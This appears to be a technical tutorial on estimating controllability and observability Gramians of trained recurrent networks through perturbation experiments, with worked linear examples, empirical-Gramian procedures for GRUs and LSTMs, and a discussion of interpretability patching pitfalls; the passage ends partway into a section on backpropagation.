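# Estimating controllability and observability subspaces of trained recurrent networks from perturbation responses

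## What makes a hidden-state direction reachable from the input or visible at the output?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time. Between steps it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which combines the newest input with what remains from earlier ones, and it computes its output from that list. The hidden state may have a few dozen entries or many thousands, but inputs to a trained network can usually push it in only some directions. Only some differences in the state affect later outputs, while others die away inside the network first.

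Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems and inferring their internal state from measurements, has studied controllability and observability together since the early 1960s. Both are properties of directions in the hidden state. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries of the state, such as unit 4 up by one and unit 9 down by a half, and it matches a single unit only by chance. It is controllable if inputs can move the state along it, and observable if moving the state along it changes the outputs. A direction can have one property without the other. This matters to anyone who edits the hidden state of a trained network to find out what it represents, because an edit that changes the output may be one that no input could have produced.

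### Small departures from one run

Write h(t) for the hidden state at step t, a vector with n entries, u(t) for the input and y(t) for the output. The network is then a pair of functions:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), u(t)),  y(t) = g(h(t))

In general f and g are nonlinear, so how far an input moves the state depends on where the state already is. The usual way round this is to pick one run (a starting state and a sequence of inputs) and to ask only about small departures from it. With δ marking a departure, to first order:

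δh(t+1) = A(t) δh(t) + B(t) δu(t),  δy(t) = C(t) δh(t)

The local Jacobians are A(t), the derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the current one; B(t), the derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the input; and C(t), the derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden state. In *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, Islam and Bhadani (2026) similarly linearise networks whose state changes continuously in time. They prove tests of controllability and observability that are exact for the linearised system. They note that these tests give only a local, first-order indication for the nonlinear network, as do all the definitions below.

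Take the T steps before some moment and change the inputs during them in any way at all. The departures of the hidden state that result form the controllability subspace for the horizon T. If the Jacobians stay constant, a system that starts from rest arrives at

δh = B u(T−1) + AB u(T−2) + … + Aᵀ⁻¹B u(0), where the last exponent is the number T−1,

so the subspace contains whatever the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on can combine to give. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Reachability of DT LTI Systems*, a chapter of lecture notes from MIT, prove that with a constant A it stops growing after n steps at the latest. When the Jacobians change from step to step that proof no longer applies, and the horizon has to be part of the definition.

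The terminology varies. Dahleh and colleagues call states that inputs can produce "reachable" and keep "controllable" for states that inputs can bring back to zero. In discrete time the two can differ. If A maps a direction to zero in one step, a state along that direction returns to zero without any input, but there may be no input that can produce that state. Work on Gramians mostly uses "controllability" where these notes use "reachability", including *emgr* (Himpe, 2018), which documents a software toolbox for computing Gramians. In that usage, the controllability subspace is the set of directions that inputs can produce.

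On the output side, the unobservable subspace consists of the directions in which a small nudge to the hidden state changes no output as the network runs for T steps. With constant Jacobians, these are the vectors v for which Cv, CAv, CA²v and so on are all zero. The observability subspace is defined as the orthogonal complement of the unobservable subspace because, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese point out in *Observability*, the unobservable states form a subspace. The visible states do not, since two visible nudges can add up to an invisible one. Any nudge splits into a part in the unobservable subspace, which has no effect on the output, and a part in the observability subspace, which accounts for the whole effect.

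The comparison between the nudged run and the original run holds all future inputs fixed, as in the definition that Dahleh and colleagues give. In a linear system this choice hardly matters, because the input only adds a known term to the output. It matters a good deal for a network that generates text, where each output becomes the next input, so a nudge that changes one word changes all later inputs. Fixing the inputs isolates the effect that travels through the hidden state. The unobservable subspace is the same whether the inputs are fixed or fed back from the outputs, since an unchanged output feeds back an unchanged input, but the size of the effect along visible directions can differ.

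### Gramians: a score for every direction

Membership of a subspace is a matter of yes or no. A Gramian is a symmetric n-by-n matrix that gives each direction a number instead. For constant Jacobians and i running from 0 to T−1, the controllability Gramian and the observability Gramian are

W_c = Σ Aⁱ B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)ⁱ,  W_o = Σ (Aᵀ)ⁱ Cᵀ C Aⁱ

where a raised ᵀ on a matrix means its transpose. Along a run of a nonlinear network, products of successive Jacobians take the place of the powers of A. W_c then uses the T steps that lead up to the chosen hidden state and W_o the T steps that follow it.

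For a unit vector v, the score vᵀW_o v is the total squared change in the output after a unit nudge along v. Kao and Hennequin (2019), in *Neuroscience out of control*, call this the energy that a pulse along v evokes. On the input side, the score vᵀW_c v is the squared component of the state along v, summed over the T steps after a unit pulse into one input channel and then over all channels. The smallest total squared input that can bring the state to v is vᵀW_c⁻¹v, which is infinite if v lies outside the controllability subspace.

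The range of W_c is also the controllability subspace, and the null space of W_o is the unobservable subspace. If the system is stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of A has magnitude less than one, both sums converge as T grows. The limits solve two linear matrix equations, W_c = A W_c Aᵀ + BBᵀ and W_o = Aᵀ W_o A + CᵀC. For a small linear system with known matrices, solving these equations gives the Gramians without simulation. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) applies the same formulas to a feedforward network by setting A to zero, which reduces W_c to BBᵀ.

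The Hankel singular values measure how much a direction contributes to the passage from input to output, which neither Gramian measures alone. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the product W_c W_o. In an exercise set by Dahleh and colleagues, inputs with a total squared size of one are applied up to some moment and then switched off. The greatest total squared output attainable from then on is the largest eigenvalue of W_c W_o. Its square root, the largest Hankel singular value, is therefore the greatest amplification from past input to future output through the present hidden state. The Hankel singular values also do not depend on the units used for the hidden state. If one hidden unit is multiplied by ten, with compensating changes in the weights, its W_c score rises a hundredfold and its W_o score falls by the same factor, but the Hankel singular values do not change.

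Balanced truncation builds on this by choosing coordinates in which the two Gramians are equal and diagonal, with the Hankel singular values along the diagonal, and keeping only the coordinates with the largest values. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to neural sequence models with a linear recurrence. It cites the standard guarantee that the worst-case gain of the error between the full and reduced systems is at most twice the sum of the discarded values.

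### A system with three directions

A system with three hidden units, one input and one output is enough to show the difference between reachable and visible directions. Let A be diagonal with entries 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, let B = (1, 1, 0) and let C = (1, 0, 1). The units h₁, h₂ and h₃ do not interact, and each keeps a fixed fraction of its value at every step. The input feeds h₁ and h₂, and the output is the sum of h₁ and h₃.

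| Direction | Fraction kept per step | Input drives it | Output reads it | Score in W_c | Score in W_o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.9 | yes | yes | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | yes | no | 1.33 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0.8 | no | yes | 0 | 2.78 |

The scores are for an unlimited horizon. A pulse of one into h₁ leaves values of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, whose squares sum to 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Over ten steps the sum would be 4.62. For h₂ the unlimited sum is 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33. The only other distinct nonzero entry in W_c is the cross term between h₁ and h₂, 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82, which arises because the single input always pushes both at once. Starting from zero, h₁ and h₂ are therefore equal after one step, and the controllability subspace is the line along (1, 1, 0). With two steps, an input of −2.5 followed by one of 2.25 brings the state to exactly (0, 1, 0), so the controllability subspace for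 two or more steps is the whole plane of h₁ and h₂.

On the output side, W_o has 5.26 and 2.78 on its diagonal and an off-diagonal entry of 3.57 linking h₁ and h₃. The unobservable subspace is the line along h₂. The link makes it much harder to see the effect of raising h₁ by one and lowering h₃ by one than the effect of changing either unit alone. The output does not change at first, and at the next step it changes by only 0.1, because the two units decay at slightly different rates.

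The product of the two Gramians has only one nonzero eigenvalue, 27.7. Its square root, 5.26, is the system's only nonzero Hankel singular value and corresponds to the route from input to output through h₁. The impulse response is consistent with this, since a pulse of one at the input produces the outputs 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, with no contribution from h₂ or h₃. Starting from rest, a system with one hidden unit that keeps 0.9 of its value and adds the input at each step would produce the same outputs as this system for any input sequence.

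Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that the state of any linear system divides into four parts: controllable and observable (like h₁), controllable but unobservable (like h₂), observable but uncontrollable (like h₃), and neither. The impulse response determines only the part that is both controllable and observable. Kalman gives the example of an electrical network whose inductor and capacitor are matched so that, from rest, the current is proportional to the voltage. The voltage changes the sum of the magnetic flux and the electric charge, but this sum doesn't affect the current. Their difference affects the current but doesn't respond to the voltage.

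### Reachable directions and editable directions

Raising h₃ by one directly in the hidden state changes the outputs from that moment on by 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. No input could have done this. The edit works because it acts as a new initial condition. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Minimal State-Space Realization* that the reachable and observable part determines the input-output relation from a zero state, whereas for arbitrary initial states the output depends on the entire observable part. Observability therefore determines whether an edit can affect the output, and controllability bears on whether the edited state resembles one the network could have reached by itself.

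Balanced truncation is therefore the wrong tool for listing the directions worth editing. It would delete h₃ without reducing accuracy on any input, even though editing the state along h₃ changes the output.

Mixed directions are more misleading. Suppose two runs of the example differ only in h₂, by an amount d, so their outputs are identical. An experimenter copies the state's component along the diagonal between h₂ and h₃ from one run into the other. This moves both units by d/2 and changes the output by d/2. The difference between the runs came from h₂, but the output changed because h₃ moved, and nothing connects the two units in normal operation. The experiment therefore wrongly suggests that the diagonal direction carries information the system uses.

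Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the same mistake is possible in language models. They call a direction "causally disconnected" if it doesn't affect the output, and "dormant" if it hardly varies on real data but would change the output if it did. Their toy network, which is close to the example above, turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and weights the three units by 0, 2 and 1 to produce the output. The first unit is disconnected and the second is dormant. Copying the component along the diagonal between them from a run with input x′ changes the output from x to x′, as copying the third unit, which carries the signal, would. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they patched a direction that an optimiser had found inside one layer. This shifted the model's preference between two names by 46.7% of its original size,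 whereas patching the entire layer activation shifted it by −8%, slightly the wrong way. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer makes the suspect direction the faithful one. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that Wu and colleagues reject the dormant-pathway reading of the GPT-2 result. Tanyel and Ayvaz's own analysis avoids the labels. To first order, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect. In the toy network, the diagonal contributes x′ − x, the unit that passes the signal contributes another x′ − x,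 and the one remaining perpendicular direction contributes −(x′ − x). This sum rule holds whichever reading is right, but it doesn't establish whether a given edit puts the network into a state that its inputs would ever produce. Determining that also requires analyzing how inputs affect the hidden state.

The controllability subspace only partly shows which hidden-state directions real text can reach. It is defined for inputs of any size and sign, while a language model receives one of a fixed list of tokens at each step. Dahleh and colleagues include an exercise in which inputs between 0 and 1 keep some systems on one side of a plane through the origin, however large the reachable subspace. So real text may never move the hidden state in a direction that counts as reachable. A direction can also be wrongly classed as unreachable, because it may be ordinary in one input sequence even if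 small changes to another cannot produce it.

### Strict rank and graded scores

If the input in the example feeds h₃ with a weight of 0.001 instead of zero, the controllability subspace grows from two dimensions to three. h₃ is then strictly as reachable as any other direction, but its score in W_c rises only from zero to about 0.000003. A second Hankel singular value also appears at about 0.00035, beside the original 5.26. Bringing the state to one unit of h₃, with the other components at zero, would take a total squared input of about 11 million, while doing the same for h₂ would take about 5.7.

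Kalman's subspaces can change dimension under arbitrarily small changes to the model, which also causes trouble for textbook algorithms that try to compute them. Moore (1981), in *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, began the modern method by addressing this fragility. He restated the theory in terms of a system's responses to injected signals, ranked directions by the strength of those responses, and used the ranking to obtain working approximations to the controllable and unobservable subspaces. Trained networks need this graded approach because training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero, so the strict test will tend to report that every direction is both reachable and visible. That result is correct but doesn't help distinguish between directions. The graded scores do, although someone has to choose a threshold.

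Neuroscientists use the scores in this graded way. Kao and Hennequin treat the high-scoring directions of W_c as a circuit's "intrinsic manifold", the patterns of activity that it tends to visit. They use this to explain why monkeys moving a cursor through a brain-computer interface struggle when a new mapping demands activity outside the manifold, where control would take much larger inputs. They also cite work by Duncker and colleagues on observability, in which a fitted model suggested that monkey motor cortex withstands stimulation with light so well because the light mostly excites weakly observable directions, whose activity decays quickly. Kao and Hennequin expected balanced truncation to also help explain how artificial networks trained on a task compute.

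### Why estimate anything when the weights are known?

Anyone with a trained network knows f and g in full, and could in principle differentiate them and apply the formulas above. This is sensible for a small network on one short run, but beyond that it is not enough, for several reasons.

The formulas describe infinitesimal perturbations, but real inputs and edits are finite. A unit that saturates may respond to a small perturbation but stop responding partway through a large one. Himpe warns that linearising at a steady state can obscure a system's transient behaviour. Gramians can be defined directly for nonlinear systems, but they require solving partial differential equations, which Himpe judges infeasible for large systems. Empirical Gramians, a compromise between the linearised and nonlinear approaches, average over simulated responses to perturbations of a chosen size.

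Even where linearisation is good enough, the size of the matrices is a problem. A hidden state with 100,000 entries has a Gramian with ten billion entries, which takes about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and every Jacobian along the run is as large. Perturbing the network and recording its responses requires only the ability to run it, and the records can be much smaller than the matrices they approximate. For trained deep networks in general, *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) uses the covariance of hidden activations over a dataset in place of W_c and builds the observability side from the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the hidden state.

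The Jacobians also change with the input sequence, and the subspaces possibly change with them, so an exact answer for one sequence need not hold for another. Islam and Bhadani describe an extreme case, a network with several resting points. Inputs may be able to steer the hidden state freely near one resting point but unable to move it to another. Two states near different resting points can also produce identical outputs, even though the observability Gramian has full rank at both.

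## How are Gramians estimated by perturbing a network and running it forward?

Both Gramians are sums of products of responses. Each column of AⁱB is the change in the state i steps after a unit pulse to one input channel reaches it. Each column of CAⁱ is the change in the output i steps after a unit nudge to one entry of the state. An experimenter can therefore compute W_c and W_o by applying these perturbations and recording the responses, without computing A, B or C. The same procedure can be run on a nonlinear system, but the result is guaranteed to equal the exact Gramian only if the system is linear.

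Moore had already proposed building Gramians from recorded responses for linear systems. In *Empirical Model Reduction of Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (1999), Lall, Marsden and Glavaski developed this idea into a general method for computing empirical Gramians of nonlinear systems. The journal version, *A subspace approach to balanced truncation for model reduction* (2002), states explicitly that the method works on data from physical experiments as well as simulations.

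### Pulses into the input, kicks to the state

Each perturbation has the form c_m R_l e_i, which combines a scale, a rotation and a direction. The directions are the standard unit vectors e₁, e₂, …, each of which picks out one input channel or one entry of the state. The rotations are r orthogonal matrices, R₁ to R_r, which turn the directions so that the perturbations also probe mixtures of channels. The scales are s positive numbers, c₁ to c_s, which set the size of the perturbations. According to Condon and Ivanov, in *Empirical balanced truncation of nonlinear systems*, the three sets are meant to cover the whole region of inputs and states in which the system can operate.

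To estimate W_c, the experimenter starts the system at rest, adds the pulse c_m R_l e_i to the input for one step, and records the state from then on. Let Δh_ilm(t) be the difference between that state and a reference. In the discrete-time form, which is the one a recurrent network needs and which van den Berg and Bosgra (2002), in *Generalized Empirical Gramians for Trajectory Relevant Nonlinear Model Reduction*, write out, the estimate is

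Ŵ_c = Σ_l Σ_m Σ_i (1 / (r s c_m²)) Σ_t Δh_ilm(t) Δh_ilm(t)ᵀ

To estimate W_o, the experimenter leaves the input alone and kicks the state itself by c_m R_l e_i. With Δy_ilm(t) for the resulting difference in the output,

Ŵ_o = Σ_l Σ_m (1 / (r s c_m²)) Σ_t R_l Ψ_lm(t) R_lᵀ

where the entry of Ψ_lm(t) in row i and column j is Δy_ilm(t)ᵀ Δy_jlm(t).

Dividing by c_m² gives the squared response per unit of pulse, and dividing by r and s averages over rotations and scales. The estimate is not divided by the number of input channels, because each channel adds its own contribution to W_c. The matrix Ψ multiplies the outputs after a kick along direction i by the outputs after a kick along direction j, so estimating the off-diagonal entries doesn't require a run with both kicks together. The factors R_l and R_lᵀ convert the result back to the original coordinates.

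The three-direction example from the previous section shows the arithmetic for one scale, c = 2, and no rotation. A pulse of 2 into the resting system puts the state at (2, 2, 0), then (1.8, 1, 0), then (1.62, 0.5, 0), and so on. Summing the outer products of these states and dividing by 4 gives 5.26 for h₁, 1.33 for h₂ and 1.82 for their cross term, as before, and zero for every entry involving h₃. For the observability Gramian, perturbing h₁ by 2 produces the outputs 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on, perturbing h₃ by 2 produces 2, 1.6, 1.28 and so on, and perturbing h₂ produces zero output. Multiplying the h₁ and h₃ series step by step, summing the products and dividing by 4 gives their cross term, 3.57.

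For a linear system, rotating the kick directions changes the individual measurements but gives the same Gramian. If the kicks go along the two diagonals between h₁ and h₃, a kick of size 1 that raises both units gives 7.59, and one that raises one unit while lowering the other gives 0.45. Converting these measurements and their cross term back to the original coordinates gives the same 5.26, 2.78 and 3.57. One rotation and one scale are therefore enough, and the empirical Gramians match the exact ones up to numerical error, as Himpe (2020) notes in *Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms*. Further rotations and scales only matter when the system is nonlinear.

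### What to subtract, and when to pulse

The original definition subtracts each response's average over time. This is harmless over an unlimited horizon, where a response that dies away has an average of zero, but it distorts the score over a short one. For example, the response of h₁ has a mean of 0.65 over its first ten steps, and subtracting that mean cuts the ten-step score from 4.62 to 0.38. Van den Berg and Bosgra subtract the resting state instead, which avoids the problem for systems that have a resting state.

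A network halfway through a sentence isn't at rest, so the natural reference is the unperturbed run, subtracted from the perturbed run at each step. Kawano and Scherpen (2019), in *Empirical Differential Gramians for Nonlinear Model Reduction*, give this a theoretical basis. They show that Gramians along a fixed trajectory can be computed from the impulse and initial-state responses of the variational system, the linear equations that govern small departures from the trajectory. The difference between a slightly perturbed run and the original run approximates those responses. Their result assumes that the input enters through a constant matrix, which excludes networks whose gates multiply inputs and states together. For these networks, the previous section's linearised equations justify the same subtraction, because the change in state k steps after a small pulse is given, to first order,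 by the product of Jacobians that goes into W_c.

To estimate which directions inputs can produce in the state at a chosen time τ, the experimenter has to pulse the input at each of the T steps before τ and read the state only at τ. Lall and colleagues instead inject one pulse at the start and sum over everything that follows. With constant Jacobians the two methods give the same sum, because only the delay between pulse and reading matters. Along a real input sequence the Jacobians change and the sums differ. Condon and Ivanov make this criticism for linear systems with time-varying coefficients, where Lall and colleagues' method doesn't return the standard controllability Gramian. For example, suppose a unit holds its value until a full stop arrives and a gate clears it. A pulse before the full stop adds a lot to the sum over the following steps, although no trace of it remains in the state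 after the full stop. The observability estimate doesn't have this problem, because its pulses all occur at τ and it sums over later outputs.

### A procedure for a GRU or an LSTM

The perturbations have to cover the full state, meaning everything that passes from one step to the next. What this includes depends on the network. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) are two common recurrent designs that use learned gates to control what information they keep. In a GRU layer, the full state is the hidden state alone. An LSTM layer passes on two vectors, a hidden state that the rest of the network also receives and a cell state that stays within the layer. An LSTM layer with n units therefore has a full state of 2n numbers, and h in the formulas stands for both vectors joined end to end. In a stack of layers, the full state joins the vectors of every layer.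 It is important to include the cell state because an LSTM can store information there that doesn't appear in the hidden state until the output gate opens. Software libraries often return the hidden state at every step but the cell state only at the end, in which case the experimenter has to run the network one step at a time.

1. Run the network on the chosen input sequence and store the inputs, the full state and the output at every step. Choose a moment τ and a horizon T.
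2. For each of the T steps before τ, each input channel, each scale and both signs, restart from the stored state, add the pulse to that step's input and run to τ. Subtract the stored state at τ and divide by the size of the pulse.
3. Add up the outer products of these differences and divide by the number of scale and sign combinations. The result is Ŵ_c.
4. For each entry of the full state, each scale and both signs, add the kick to the stored state at τ and run on for T steps with the stored inputs. Subtract the stored outputs, divide by the signed size of the kick, and stack the differences into one column of a matrix Y, which has a column for every state entry.
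5. Compute YᵀY for each scale and sign and average. The result is Ŵ_o.

If the network reads tokens, the pulse is applied to the embedding, the vector that represents a token at the input. Computing Ŵ_c requires runs for every input channel at each of the T steps, and computing Ŵ_o requires runs for every entry of the full state. Which takes more compute depends on the horizon and the sizes of the embedding and the state.

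Some perturbations put the network in a state it could never otherwise reach. Van den Berg and Bosgra raise this problem for chemical plants, where a perturbation can push a concentration below zero or above one, and say that earlier papers on empirical Gramians had not discussed it. They restricted the perturbed states to an allowed range. Gated networks have similar limits. Each entry of a GRU's hidden state is a weighted average of its previous value and a number between −1 and 1, so a network that starts from zero never leaves that range. In an LSTM, each entry of the hidden state has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the cell state, but perturbing only one of the two vectors can make the signs differ.

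### Why the kicks come in pairs

A finite kick picks up curvature as well as slope. Write the response to a kick of size c as ca + c²b plus smaller terms, where a is the linear response that the Gramian is meant to measure and b the second-order one. The outer product divided by c² is then

aaᵀ + c(abᵀ + baᵀ) + terms of order c²

The response to the opposite kick is −ca + c²b, which gives the same expression with a minus sign before the middle term. Averaging the two expressions removes that term, and the remaining error shrinks with the square of the kick size instead of in proportion to it. Part of that error, c²bbᵀ, comes from second-order effects. Half the difference between the two responses is ca plus third-order terms, so forming the outer product from it instead removes the second-order effects. This version also doesn't need the reference run, since the reference cancels.

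A single tanh unit with a current input of 1 shows how large these errors can be. Each score below is the squared response divided by the squared kick.

| Size of kick | Upward kick only | Downward kick only | Average of the two | Difference taken first | Exact linearised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.580 | 0.311 | 0.232 | 0.176 |

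The large upward kick moves further into saturation and the large downward kick moves out of it, so the one-sided estimates differ by a factor of fourteen. Pairing the upward and downward kicks almost corrects the estimate for the small kick, but not for the large one. The remaining discrepancy is an error if the experimenter wanted the slope at 1, but not if they wanted the typical response between 0 and 2.

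### State covariance under ordinary inputs

*Controllability and Observability Covariance Matrices for the Analysis and Order Reduction* (Hahn, Edgar and Marquardt, 2003) replaces the original Gramians with covariance matrices. The input can be any signal, including recorded data, and the experimenter computes the covariance of the resulting states. For a linear system with impulse inputs, model reduction with these matrices is the same as ordinary balanced truncation. The covariance is easy to compute for a trained network, since it only requires running the network on a dataset, storing the hidden states and computing one matrix. Himpe points out that reducing a system by its controllability Gramian alone amounts to proper orthogonal decomposition, which is principal component analysis applied to the states.

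What the covariance measures depends on the input. For a stable linear system at its long-run statistics,

Cov(h) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aⁱ B Γ(j − i) Bᵀ (Aᵀ)ʲ

where Γ(k) is the covariance between inputs k steps apart. If the inputs are independent from step to step and from channel to channel, with variance one, all terms with i ≠ j disappear and the rest is exactly W_c. Real text is nothing like that, since neighbouring words depend heavily on one another.

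If the input to the three-direction example alternates between 1 and −1, the state soon alternates between (0.53, 0.67, 0) and the opposite point. The state covariance then has only one nonzero eigenvalue, although two well-chosen inputs can reach any point in the plane of h₁ and h₂. The covariance also ranks h₂ above h₁, whereas W_c scores h₁ four times as high as h₂. Keeping the highest-variance unit would therefore mean keeping h₂, which the output never reads. Lawrence, Myatt and Camphouse warn more generally in *On Model Reduction via Empirical Balanced Truncation* that data on how inputs drive the state can miss behaviour that matters at the output.

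Covariance can also be large in a direction where a local W_c is zero. If a network settles into one region of its state space for English and another for French, the covariance over a mixed dataset has a large component along the line between the regions. Small changes to an English sentence may be unable to move the state along that line, in which case a local W_c would be zero there. Covariance measures how much the state varies across the data, whereas W_c measures how much inputs could move it near one run. Covariance is therefore the more direct measure for judging whether an edited state resembles those the network normally visits, but it is a poor guide to what an unusual or adversarial input might do.

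Van den Berg and Bosgra estimate W_c from ordinary inputs. They collect the departures of the state in a matrix X and the recent inputs at each step in a matrix U. In a linear system, X = KU, where K contains the blocks B, AB, A²B and so on. Multiplying X by a right inverse of U recovers K, and KKᵀ is the controllability Gramian with the correlations of the input removed. The right inverse exists only if the rows of U are linearly independent. The alternating input fails this condition because each value is minus the one before, so their effects cannot be separated.

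### The cross Gramian and the emgr software

A system with as many outputs as inputs also has a cross Gramian, which puts both halves of the problem into one matrix:

W_X = Σ Aⁱ B C Aⁱ

The empirical version of W_X combines the two kinds of experiment. To compute the entry in row a and column b, the experimenter takes the response of state entry a to a pulse into input channel m, multiplies it step by step by the response of output m to a kick of state entry b, and sums the products over steps and channels. Himpe and Ohlberger (2014) introduced this method for systems with several inputs and outputs. If the system is symmetric, meaning that input i affects output j exactly as input j affects output i, the absolute eigenvalues of W_X are the Hankel singular values. Any system with one input and one output is symmetric, and in the three-direction example the only nonzero eigenvalue of W_X is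 indeed 5.26.

Himpe and Ohlberger (2013, *A Unified Software Framework for Empirical Gramians*) tested the cross Gramian on a random nonlinear system with 100 states, ten inputs and ten outputs. Using it to reduce the system to ten states gave about the same error as balanced truncation in half the time. Few trained networks can use the cross Gramian directly, because it requires a symmetric system with as many inputs as outputs. In a language model, for example, the embedding and the list of output scores differ in length, and symmetry is unlikely. A variant for such systems sums the inputs into one input and the outputs into one output. It would miss a direction that raises one output and lowers another by the same amount, because the two changes cancel in the sum.

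The standard implementation of all these estimators is emgr, a toolbox that Himpe has maintained for a decade. It runs in MATLAB and Octave, and Himpe has since added a Python version. The user supplies the state equation, the output function, the numbers of inputs, states and outputs, the time step and horizon, and a letter that selects one of seven types of Gramian. By default, the toolbox uses both signs and limits the rotations to the identity and its negative, a simplification that Lall and colleagues had suggested. It therefore perturbs one input or state entry at a time. Himpe considers this sufficient in many practical cases, though Himpe and Ohlberger acknowledge that such a basic set may not reflect all the dynamics when states interact. The inputs can be impulses, steps, frequency sweeps or random binary signals.

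By default, emgr subtracts nothing from the responses. The user can select a reference to subtract, but the built-in options are all constants, such as the resting state, the final state or the average over time, and don't include the unperturbed run. The toolbox is also designed for differential equations, although users can supply their own solver, which could be a wrapper around the recurrent network's own update. For a single network, it may be simpler to implement the five steps above directly.

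### What the estimate means when the network is nonlinear

The range of an exact W_c is a set of states that inputs can produce. An empirical Gramian of a nonlinear network averages squared responses over the chosen kicks, and its range may include states that no input can produce. Suppose one input feeds two hidden units, where one unit copies the input when it is positive and the other copies its size when it is negative. A positive pulse c puts the state at (c, 0) and a pulse of −c puts it at (0, c), so single pulses reach only two half-lines. Two correct calculations give Gramians with different ranges, and neither range matches those half-lines. Averaging the squared responses over both signs gives equal scores for both units and full rank, so the range is the whole plane. Subtracting one response from the other before squaring gives rank one, and the range lies along the direction that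 raises one unit and lowers the other, which no pulse produces.

There is no known answer to check such an estimate against, as van den Berg and Bosgra acknowledge, so they tested their method in two stages on a three-state model of a chemical reactor. On the linearised model, the diagonal entries of the estimated W_c agreed with the exact ones to within 0.01%. They then ran the same estimator on the nonlinear model. W_c barely changed, but the largest entry of W_o rose from 2,005 to 2,392. Most of that difference presumably reflects nonlinearity, since the linear test had already verified the procedure. The same check would suit a recurrent network small enough to linearise exactly.

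The case for averaging over a region comes largely from chemical engineering. In the two-page paper *On the Use of Empirical Gramians for Controllability and Observability Analysis*, Singh and Hahn (2005) found that empirical Gramians can represent a nonlinear system over its operating region more accurately than Gramians of the linearised system, and that they are easier to interpret than the algebraic tests of nonlinear control theory. Their earlier work explains that linearisation can mislead because analyses around different operating points may contradict each other, with no way to tell which holds for the whole region.

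*Optimal Sensor Location for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems via Empirical Gramians* (Singh and Hahn, 2003) also shows that empirical Gramians, like exact ones, depend on how the variables are scaled. Singh and Hahn used W_o to decide where to place a sensor in a simulated distillation column with 32 states. With the original variables, the best location by this analysis was the 6th state, some way from the top. After they divided every variable by its resting value, it was the 32nd, at the bottom, where most columns respond least. They judged the rescaled result misleading for this column. Dividing hidden units by their standard deviations could mislead in the same way.

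Condon and Ivanov report a case in which averaging did worse than linearising. They approximated a 30-node electrical circuit with strongly nonlinear resistors by a larger model with 930 states, whose response to impulses can be calculated exactly, and then reduced that model to three states. Gramians from the linear part alone gave a root-mean-square error of 0.026. The method of Lall and colleagues, with eight pulse sizes between −5 and 5, gave 0.075. With a single pulse size of 0.20 or 0.22, the reduced model was unstable. Condon and Ivanov were arguing for their own method, and one circuit is limited evidence, but the result shows that including more of the nonlinear behaviour doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

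After ten years of work on emgr, Himpe concludes that empirical Gramians typically give an acceptable approximate answer however complicated the system. He also cautions that they work well only when the operating region surrounds a single resting state. If the responses never settle there, the result resembles a Gramian for a limited time window. The responses of a network that reads text usually don't settle, so its estimates should always be reported with the time horizon and the run that produced them.

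In a 2026 study, Islam and Bhadani applied the method to a very small neural differential equation, a network that outputs the rate of change of a state. They trained it to imitate a circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor, whose state consists of the capacitor's voltage and the current. The network had three layers of 64 units and was trained on 1,500 simulated runs with added noise. Islam and Bhadani then expanded the state into five features (the two entries, their squares and their product) and estimated Gramians of these features for both the circuit and the network, using perturbations of 0.05.

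| Gramian | System | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| W_c | Circuit | 5.782, 1.269, 0.348, 0.145, 0.024 |
| W_c | Network | 5.815, 1.275, 0.347, 0.145, 0.024 |
| W_o | Circuit | 2.659, 0.295, 0.168, 0.022, 0.002 |
| W_o | Network | 2.703, 0.299, 0.169, 0.022, 0.002 |

The eigenvalues agree to within 2%, which suggests that the network learned how strongly the circuit responds as well as the paths it follows. But close eigenvalues don't show that the directions agree. All the training runs used the same constant input of one volt, so the training data didn't include the circuit's response to a change of input. The circuit also has only two variables, both known, reachable and visible, so it doesn't test the harder problem with a recurrent network, which is to find a few reachable or visible directions among hundreds that have no physical meaning.

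## How can backpropagation find the directions that affect the output?

Perturbing the hidden state in one direction shows how that direction affects every later output, so an experimenter who wants the whole of W_o has to perturb every direction in turn. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, instead starts from one output and finds how sensitive it is to every entry of every earlier hidden state. If only a few directions in a wide hidden state affect the output, a few backward passes can find them all.

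### One backward pass

Choose a later step s and a vector η with one weight for each output channel. The product ηᵀy(s) is a single number, such as the score of one word minus the score of another. Its gradient with respect to h(s) is C(s)ᵀη, and the chain rule carries the gradient back one step at a time:

g(s) = C(s)ᵀη,  g(t) = A(t)ᵀ g(t+1) for t = s−1, s−2, …

In control theory, the adjoint system runs backwards using transposed Jacobians, and each g(t) is an adjoint snapshot. To first order, perturbing h(t) by a small δ changes the chosen output combination by g(t)ᵀδ.

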